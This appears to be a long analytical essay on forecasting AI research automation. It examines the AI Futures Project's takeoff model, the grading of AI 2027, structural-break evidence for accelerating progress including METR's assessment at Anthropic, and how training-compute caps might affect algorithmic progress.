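In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead presented the group's later simulation model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model describes research inside the leading AI company in more detail and leaves out the wider economy.

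The main inputs are the company's compute and human staff, whose future growth the modellers specify. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, determines the coding ability and research taste (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results) of the company's AI. Coding ability lets the company carry out experiments faster, and research taste makes each experiment more valuable. Together with the supply of experimental compute, these two abilities determine how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Higher efficiency increases effective compute, which raises both abilities again.

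The first milestone is an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers' taste and makes human researchers obsolete. After that, shortages of experimental compute limit the value of still faster coding, so further acceleration depends mainly on taste. With Lifland's median values, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of his simulations, successive doublings instead get shorter.

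METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows the core of this loop with 8 parameters instead of 33. In it, Thomas Kwa treats coding and taste as one kind of work:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (ln(A · C) − ln E))

L is human labour, C is compute, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI automates, and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for benchmark scores. E is the effective compute at which f is one half, and v determines how quickly f rises from there. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so raising f from 50 to 90 percent gives each remaining task five times as many people. If α is 0.2, this speeds up research by only 38 percent. If 1/v is 2.5, the same increase in f requires 243 times as much effective compute, which is a little over two years of growth at the rates Kwa assumed for early 2026.

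The original AI Futures model used METR's time horizon to set its equivalent of E. The modellers expressed the horizon as a function of effective compute, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculated the effective compute at which AI would reach it. The simulation then determines when that much effective compute is reached. Unlike a line fitted to release dates, the simulation allows for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI speeding up research. But the compute requirement still depends on the guessed horizon, for which the modellers considered values as far apart as one month and 100 years.

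### How one judged parameter moves the date

The modellers argue that each doubling of the time horizon should take less effective compute than the last, because the horizon must become infinite at some point if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length. A single parameter sets how much less each doubling takes.

A small change in the length of each doubling has a large effect over many doublings. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily and the time horizon takes 4 months to double next. If every later doubling also takes 4 months, twenty doublings take 80 months. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, twenty doublings take about 35 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The two curves differ little at first. Three doublings take 12 months in one case and 10.8 in the other, a difference well within the uncertainty of METR's measurements.

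When Kokotajlo switched from the accelerating curve to a plain exponential and left his other parameters alone, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. According to METR, varying the same parameter more widely can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo leaned against treating the horizon's faster growth since 2024 as support for the accelerating curve. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. They can't keep expanding that training at the same pace. With the recent doubling time of about 4 months, even the plain exponential gave a date of 2030.

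Changes to the equations can matter as much as changes to the parameters. With Lifland's median values, one version of the *AI 2027* timelines model predicted a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, in January 2027, while the new model predicted December 2031. About two of those five years came from a weaker effect of early automation. The older model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a programming error. Including experimental compute as an input added about one more year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that such improvements had changed its forecasts more than new evidence had.

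*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon as an anchor. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he regarded as roughly a lower bound, the growth would take 44 months.

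All three anchors gave similar dates, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for each anchor, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The anchors also share the rest of the model, so an error in how it models research would affect all three.

### Testing against history and a plain trend

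A standard test of a forecasting model is to fit it to early data and see how well it predicts later data, as Erdil and colleagues did for chess. Kwa thinks such a backtest is probably not feasible for his model, because it mainly concerns the automation of AI research, and very little of that happened before 2025. A modeller could still test the link between compute and capability on older data, but that would not test the feedback from automated research to AI progress.

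Davidson's model has now been partly tested. With his original inputs, it predicted fully capable AI around 2040. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have since grown faster than he expected, and with updated inputs the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Much of the original forecast's apparent error could therefore come from its inputs. The update doesn't test whether AI research responds to automation as the equations assume.

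A model with 33 parameters should also forecast better than a straight line through the same data, but comparing their forecasts can't yet distinguish the two well. According to AI Futures Project, its detailed simulations look roughly exponential until AI gets close to the Automated Coder, and only then bend upwards. Before the bend, the simulation and the line predict nearly the same data.

Simulation-based forecasts and trend extrapolations can also be wrong at the same time. In Naam's comparison, the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend implied. This doesn't show whether the feedback loop is too strong or too weak, because the METR extrapolation has no feedback loop and also overpredicted growth.

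### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also compare a dated scenario with what actually happened. They give each quantity they grade a pace, where 100 percent means it moved as fast as the scenario described. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65 percent.

The results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted for a leading company.

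The overall figure also depends on the graders' choice to average over categories, such as compute and revenue. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have raised the mean to 75 percent and the median to 84 percent, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The result for a single prediction can also depend on the baseline. Progress on METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was 104 percent of the pace in a typical simulation that matched the scenario's dates, but 66 percent of the pace in the curve that the forecasters originally published, which contained a graphing error.

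In August, the group put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent to project a date. The scenario began in April 2025 and reached full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At a constant fraction p of its pace, the date is

2025.25 + 1.75 / p

or mid-2027 for a p of 0.75. The formula gives late 2027 for 65 percent and early 2027 for 90 percent. It assumes that the whole scenario stretches evenly, although the model behind the forecasts contains a feedback loop that could make a small early delay much larger or smaller later on.

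### Revisions in 2026

The forecasters changed their dates by more than the grades alone would suggest. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of new METR results, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new doubling times were based on noisy measurements, while the lower requirement was a new judgement by Kokotajlo. In August, the forecasters moved their dates only slightly earlier.

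A much larger revision followed on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

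Part of the revision came from filtering the old model, which means keeping only the simulations that agree with the new estimate. The update compares the result with simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
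| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

February is an early date for a model that had just failed to predict an important development. Filtering favours simulations in which automation was already strong, and these usually go on to accelerate. They come from the edge of the modellers' original range, where the distributions, which were set by judgement, had received the least scrutiny. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May produced later dates. Filtering doesn't change the equations, so it can't add a missing mechanism. The forecasters looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

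Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well the data support the estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

### What a grade can reveal about the mechanism

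In August, reality was behind *AI 2027* on most measures. By November, the speed-up from AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be correct, because the first averaged many quantities and the second covered only one. A single pace for the whole scenario obscures the speed-up from AI, which is the variable that matters most to a model of feedback.

Forecasters can learn more about a model's mechanisms by grading each step in its causal chain than by grading only the final date, because errors in different steps can cancel out. If compute grows on schedule but capability lags, the model probably overstates what compute contributes. If capability is on schedule but research doesn't speed up, the problem lies in the step from capability to research.

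Uplift is one of the hardest steps to measure. It received a poor grade for 2025 largely because *AI 2027* had set its starting value too high, and the low pace mostly reflects the later correction. The scenario predates METR's trial, which found that early-2025 tools slowed programmers down, and AI Futures Project later explained that it had lowered the baseline in response.

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle the matter either, because they can support conflicting views about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same benchmark results but disagree about timing because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

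Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, a late Automated Coder won't count against the model. The group now also simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce compute. After such a policy, forecasters could rerun the saved model with the compute and staff that companies actually had. Any remaining error would then come from the equations and the parameters set by judgment, not from a bad guess about investment.

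## Two measured changes in the rate of progress

The simulation models are built on the assumption that AI speeds up AI research. Researchers have tried to measure whether progress has already sped up. Epoch AI found that the best public score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in the spring of 2024. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and found a change of similar size starting in October 2025. Both results are structural breaks in a reduced-form trend, and such breaks can appear by chance more easily than one might expect.

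### Testing for a change of slope

The usual test compares a single straight line with two lines that meet. Let S be the capability score, t the date and τ the date of a possible break:

S = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If c is zero, the slope doesn't change and the trend is a single line. An analyst who knows τ in advance, perhaps because a law took effect that day, can estimate c and divide the estimate by its standard error. A result above 2 or below −2 counts as evidence of a break, because results that extreme would occur only about 5 percent of the time if c were zero.

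Analysts of AI progress usually choose τ after seeing the data, by having a program try every date and keep the one that fits best. Testing so many dates makes it easy to find a break in what is only noise. Testing 20 unrelated dates at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false break 64 percent of the time. The problem is smaller in practice because neighbouring dates split the data in nearly the same way, but the ordinary threshold is still too lenient. One remedy is to simulate many straight-line records with realistic noise, run the whole search on each, and count how often the best break looks as good as the one in the real data.

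Breaks near the end of a short series are the hardest to confirm. Suppose that a new score arrives every three months and that scores scatter around the trend by about 2 points. If we fit the new line by itself, the standard error of its slope shrinks quickly as scores accumulate:

| Time since the break | Scores | Standard error of the new slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 11 points a year |
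| 1 year | 4 | 3.6 points a year |
| 2 years | 8 | 1.2 points a year |

An increase from 8 to 15 points a year would be invisible after six months, borderline after one year and obvious after two.

Requiring the two lines to meet reduces the one-year standard error to about 1.5, if we know the old line precisely. This precision comes from assuming that scores don't jump at the break. If they jump by 5 points and then keep rising at the old 8 points a year, a line fitted to the first four quarterly scores and required to meet the old one will have a slope of nearly 15 points a year.

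A total's growth rate can also change while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

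### The best public scores after April 2024

Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fitted two lines joined at each of 5,000 possible break dates and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90 percent acceleration. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024.

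To account for the greater flexibility of two lines, Epoch AI compared the fits using two criteria, AIC and BIC. A lower score is better on both. A closer fit lowers the score, while each parameter adds 2 points to AIC and, with 17 records, 2.8 points to BIC.

| | One straight line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The model with a break does moderately better on both AIC and BIC. These totals imply that a single line explains about 94 percent of the variation in the record scores, against 96.5 percent for two lines. They also count the break date as an ordinary parameter, which probably understates the advantage of searching through 5,000 dates. If the date counted as three parameters, the break would still have a slightly lower AIC, at 47.6 against 48.8, but the straight line would have the lower BIC, at 50.4 against 52.7.

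Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models. A trend with a break scored better than a straight line in 90 percent of them on AIC and in about 80 percent on BIC. Refitting the break to resampled data gave 90 percent intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the acceleration and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Resampling shows how much the result depends on individual models, but not how often the same search would find a break in data without one.

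The earlier rate is less reliable than the later one. Only six of the 17 records come from before the break, and three of those fall within eight weeks in the winter of 2021–2022. The best score rose from 104 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. It rose only 1.5 points more by April 2024, with that month's version of GPT-4 Turbo. The average of 8.3 points a year combines this fast rise with a nearly flat year, so the later acceleration could partly be a return to the earlier pace. The oldest scores are also very uncertain, and Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI found much the same break when it excluded data from before 2023, but the earlier rate in that analysis is based almost entirely on the flat year after GPT-4.

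Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and just after the end of the interval for the break's date. The requirement that the two fitted lines meet may explain the gap, because joined lines can reproduce a sudden jump only by steepening before it happens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had also raised the record by 4 points in May 2024, so some of the faster progress came before reasoning models.

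In April 2026, Epoch AI repeated the analysis, this time judging curves only by how well they predicted later data. It used four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The eight curves it tested ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series and measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the procedure.

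Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the first three. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line was best for WeirdML. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks.

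The version with separate lines has no break within either group of models. This fits Haavelmo's view that a relation often appears to break because it leaves something out, in this case the type of training. But the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that developers made within a few months, including more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computing power per answer. The data can't show which mattered. All three series that sped up also consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of work.

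The new pace has lasted. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest public score had risen linearly since the first reasoning models, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study of the pace of progress inside a frontier company. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, past algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to the same article.

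METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR's plainer statement that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before.

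METR's more cautious overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also covers doubts about the index and about the internal evidence, which METR's own staff interpreted differently. METR considered a large acceleration surprising in principle because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

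The break is only a year old, so the difficulties of a short final segment apply. If METR or Anthropic picked October 2025 because the line bends there, an interval that treats the date as fixed is too narrow. Epoch AI's public analysis could not have found a break that late in 2025, because it left out the first and last tenth of its period, so it can't confirm the date.

The 2024 break also affects METR's two-year comparison, because the period from October 2023 to October 2025 includes six months from before April 2024. At Epoch AI's rates of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, progress over those two years would average 13.7 points a year. Progress that stayed at 15.5 points would then appear to speed up by 13 percent in the following year. This effect is far too small to account for a factor of 1.9.

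### Public models and unreleased ones

Anthropic's public models alone support a weaker conclusion. Zvi considers it defensible to read them as showing that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. If so, later models should remain about equally far above the old trend line, whereas the distance should keep growing if the slope changed.

Three unreleased models in METR's series help to distinguish the two. The Indian Express lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. Zvi argues that their scores rule out the single step. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration previously reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these models.

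Such a comparison is fair only if it treats old and new models alike. Suppose an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, three months before release. The last year would then contain 15 months of progress, and a constant trend would appear to speed up 1.25-fold. Leaving out unreleased models from earlier years would cause a similar error. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the series as covering every model Anthropic has built, which would avoid the second error.

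The steady 14 points a year on the public index is compatible with METR's finding, because the index trend tracks the best released model from any company. But it suggests that some of Anthropic's acceleration may be catching up with other companies. In February 2024, Anthropic held the ECI record with Claude 3 Opus, at 126.6. By the end of September 2025, its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 146.4, while the record stood at 150. Anthropic had gained about 12.5 points a year, and the record had risen by about 14.8. If AECI moves in step with the ECI, growth at 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate is only about 1.6 times the record's rate over the same period. METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 among the reasons it may have overstated the acceleration.

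### Attributing the acceleration without an experiment

METR estimated AI's contribution mainly by eliminating other explanations. A direct measurement would have required Anthropic to withhold AI from some teams for months and compare their progress with that of the others. METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez, it then reasoned that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026.

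The 80 percent refers to the increase in the rate and not to all progress. If T is the new rate divided by the old one and s is AI's share of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1 + (1 − s)(T − 1) times the old rate. AI therefore multiplies the rate by

T / (1 + (1 − s)(T − 1))

If T is 1.9 and s is 0.8, progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI speeds it up by a further factor of 1.6. The table shows how much these results depend on the estimates of T and s.

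| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.9-fold | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

A total of exactly 2 gives 1.67, in line with the 1.7-fold speed-up behind the AI Futures Project's November revision.

Attribution by elimination has the same weakness as the Solow residual, because any cause the analyst overlooks ends up in the remainder. For example, a new training method could make each increase in compute add more index points. Progress would then speed up without faster growth in compute, staff or data, and without any help from AI.

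The 2024 break also weakens the argument based on how long the acceleration has lasted. If reasoning models caused the break, a single change of method sustained a higher rate of progress for two years, while Anthropic's acceleration had lasted only one year. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and thinks AI's share has grown since. A gradual rise in that share would be better evidence for AI's role than the size of the acceleration, particularly if the teams that used AI most had also sped up most.

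Evidence about the work itself is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The increase in output is smaller if agents write longer code for the same purpose or write code for less important purposes.

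Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

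METR (2026) had already raised doubts in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey, and cited its own earlier evidence that people estimate such gains poorly.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold productivity gain should mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely for the models of the time. The claimed twelvefold gain is three times as large, although it concerns a stronger model.

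The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions had affected its conclusions, but not what the missing data showed. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

The acceleration could also be narrower than it looks, because the index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. However, METR noted that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

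### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day of publication in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic had removed details of what was driving the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

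METR was more critical of Anthropic's own public risk report from August. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the report understated the acceleration under way at the time. The dispute matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic said in August that its models were below this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

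In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic placed the model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing from the next day in which the company determined that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in existing models. The determination is therefore partly a forecast, and it assumes that the recent trend will continue.

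McCandlish also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. If Anthropic published scores and training dates for all its models, including unreleased ones, outsiders could test for the break themselves. This would not reveal how Anthropic trained the models.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The finding is another problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumes a constant ratio of capability growth to compute growth. If Anthropic's capability growth nearly doubled while compute grew no faster than before, that ratio nearly doubled too.

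Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon, estimated their ratio from OpenAI's record and counted all research and development compute. METR's result concerns a benchmark index at Anthropic and rules out only faster growth in training compute. The model could therefore account for part of the acceleration if growth in experimental compute sped up. Its forecasts were meant to hold only until AI improvement becomes self-sustaining, but AI assistance can change the ratio well before then.

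METR's figures also imply a very large increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose that training compute produced half of Anthropic's earlier growth and better algorithms the other half, as in model Y. If the old rate is set at 1, the new rate is 1.9. Compute still contributes 0.5, so the contribution of algorithms must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8-fold. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, algorithms would have contributed only 0.68 without it, which means AI assistance roughly doubled the pace of algorithmic progress.

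If λ equals 1 in the equation for ideas, doubling that pace takes twice the research effort, before ideas get harder to find. This requires about nine times as much effective labour if labour has a third of the weight in research effort, but only three times as much if it has two thirds. If METR's attribution is right but Anthropic's staff greatly exaggerate their gains, then either labour has a larger weight or AI also gets more out of each experiment.

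The change also affects how much a compute slowdown would reduce the pace of progress. If the extra 0.9 did not depend on compute growth at all, halving compute growth would reduce the pace from 1.9 to 1.4, or by 26 percent instead of 50 percent. But AI assistants run on chips, and better assistants come partly from larger training runs. The more their contribution depends on compute, the closer the reduction would be to the original 50 percent.

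## Predicting the effect of compute caps and thresholds

A cap on training compute is a hard test of whether a structural model can evaluate a policy in advance. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, so nobody has been able to fit a model to a period when it was flat. A forecast of a cap's effect therefore depends on how the model extrapolates beyond its data, where two very simple equations can give opposite answers.

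### Two equations for capability

Let Q be capability, A algorithmic efficiency and C training compute. The usual model makes capability proportional to effective compute:

Q = A · C

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare this with their extreme case of algorithms that pay off only at large scale:

Q = min(A, C) · C

Suppose that A and C both equal 1 when a government freezes training compute, and that researchers then make algorithms ten times as efficient.

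| | A | C | Q = A · C | Q = min(A, C) · C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the freeze | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold during the freeze | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Compute rises tenfold after the freeze | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

During the freeze, capability rises tenfold under the first equation and not at all under the second. The two equations agree again once compute catches up, so under the second the freeze only postpones the gains from research. If a government lifted the cap, capability would then jump 100-fold under the second equation, compared with tenfold under the first.

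Both equations can fit the same history because min(A, C) equals A whenever A is no larger than C. If algorithms and compute both grew 3-fold a year from the same starting point, capability grew 9-fold a year under either equation. Analysts can't use A to tell which equation is right, since they calculate it by dividing capability by compute. Under the second equation, this gives min(A, C), which can't exceed C. If researchers had already found algorithms far ahead of the available compute, measured efficiency would grow exactly as fast as compute, and analysts would attribute that growth to new research when it came from having more chips to use existing algorithms.

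A cap might also take time to bind. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold a year for five years, C ends up 7.6 times as large as A. If compute were then frozen, efficiency could keep growing 3-fold a year for about 22 months before the second equation stopped capability from rising. An evaluation after one year would show that the cap had not yet interfered with algorithmic progress.

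Under the second equation, models of a fixed small size stop improving once A exceeds their compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment found improvements at a fixed small scale, so this equation is too extreme. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains grow with compute, so the first equation is too simple.

A long cap may also encourage developers to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If it is strong enough, capability could keep rising under a freeze even if the second equation had fitted every earlier observation.

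A company that expects the cap to lapse in two years may instead keep preparing algorithms for large runs. The relation between A, C and Q comes from years when everyone expected compute to grow, so it may change when policy does, as the Lucas critique implies.

### What past innovations needed

Researchers can also look at how much compute past innovations used. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the initial training of a language model on text. They come from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and the two companies' earlier models that these built on. Barnett chose innovations that developers had used, rather than those that researchers cited most often.

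For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The total for the Transformer, for example, includes versions trained only to test the effect of removing a component. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods take few operations to test but only work on many chips at once. One such method is ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips.

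| Innovation | Operations in the original paper | Chip speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text (2016) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, which stabilises training (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster calculation within the Transformer (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

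Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many such innovations carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers don't need to train a whole model to check the result.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. A cap on total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have excluded about half, as would a cap on hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform about 8,000 trillion operations a second. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

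The requirements have been rising, however. Among innovations that used a non-negligible number of operations, the number grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and chip speed grew 2.1-fold. Both grew much faster than hardware performance per dollar, which improves 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continue until 2028, a typical innovation will use 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thought caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they are only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

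A count of published innovations leaves out much of the compute behind them. It omits unreported failed experiments and later tests of whether a method still works at large scale. It also omits the earlier research that each innovation built on, so a cap that prevented one discovery might have prevented others that depended on it. But researchers with plenty of chips may have used more compute than they needed. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that went into the innovations, but not on the compute they required.

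The sample also omits post-training and closed models such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Some papers don't give enough detail for an estimate. Developers tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

The count also gives every innovation the same weight, which is a more serious problem for predicting a cap's effect. The Transformer needed about 1 percent of the chip speed that the eight-chip cap would have allowed, so researchers could easily have invented it under the cap. But its advantage over older networks appears to grow with compute, and a developer restricted to small runs would have gotten only a small part of the benefit. In the second equation, such an invention raises A without raising Q. A cap that allows half the innovations could therefore allow much less than half the progress, or more than half if the excluded innovations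 were minor.

The effect also depends on which compute the cap covers. Barnett's hypothetical caps apply to research, while a government might restrict only the final training run. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of frontier experiments is x · K / C, where K is experimental compute. If a cap on final runs stops C from growing while K keeps tripling every year, laboratories can run three times as many frontier-sized experiments as the year before. If the number of these experiments limits research, the cap could speed up algorithmic progress.

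### Thresholds in current law

Existing laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to determine which models and developers have extra duties, but they don't prohibit large training runs.

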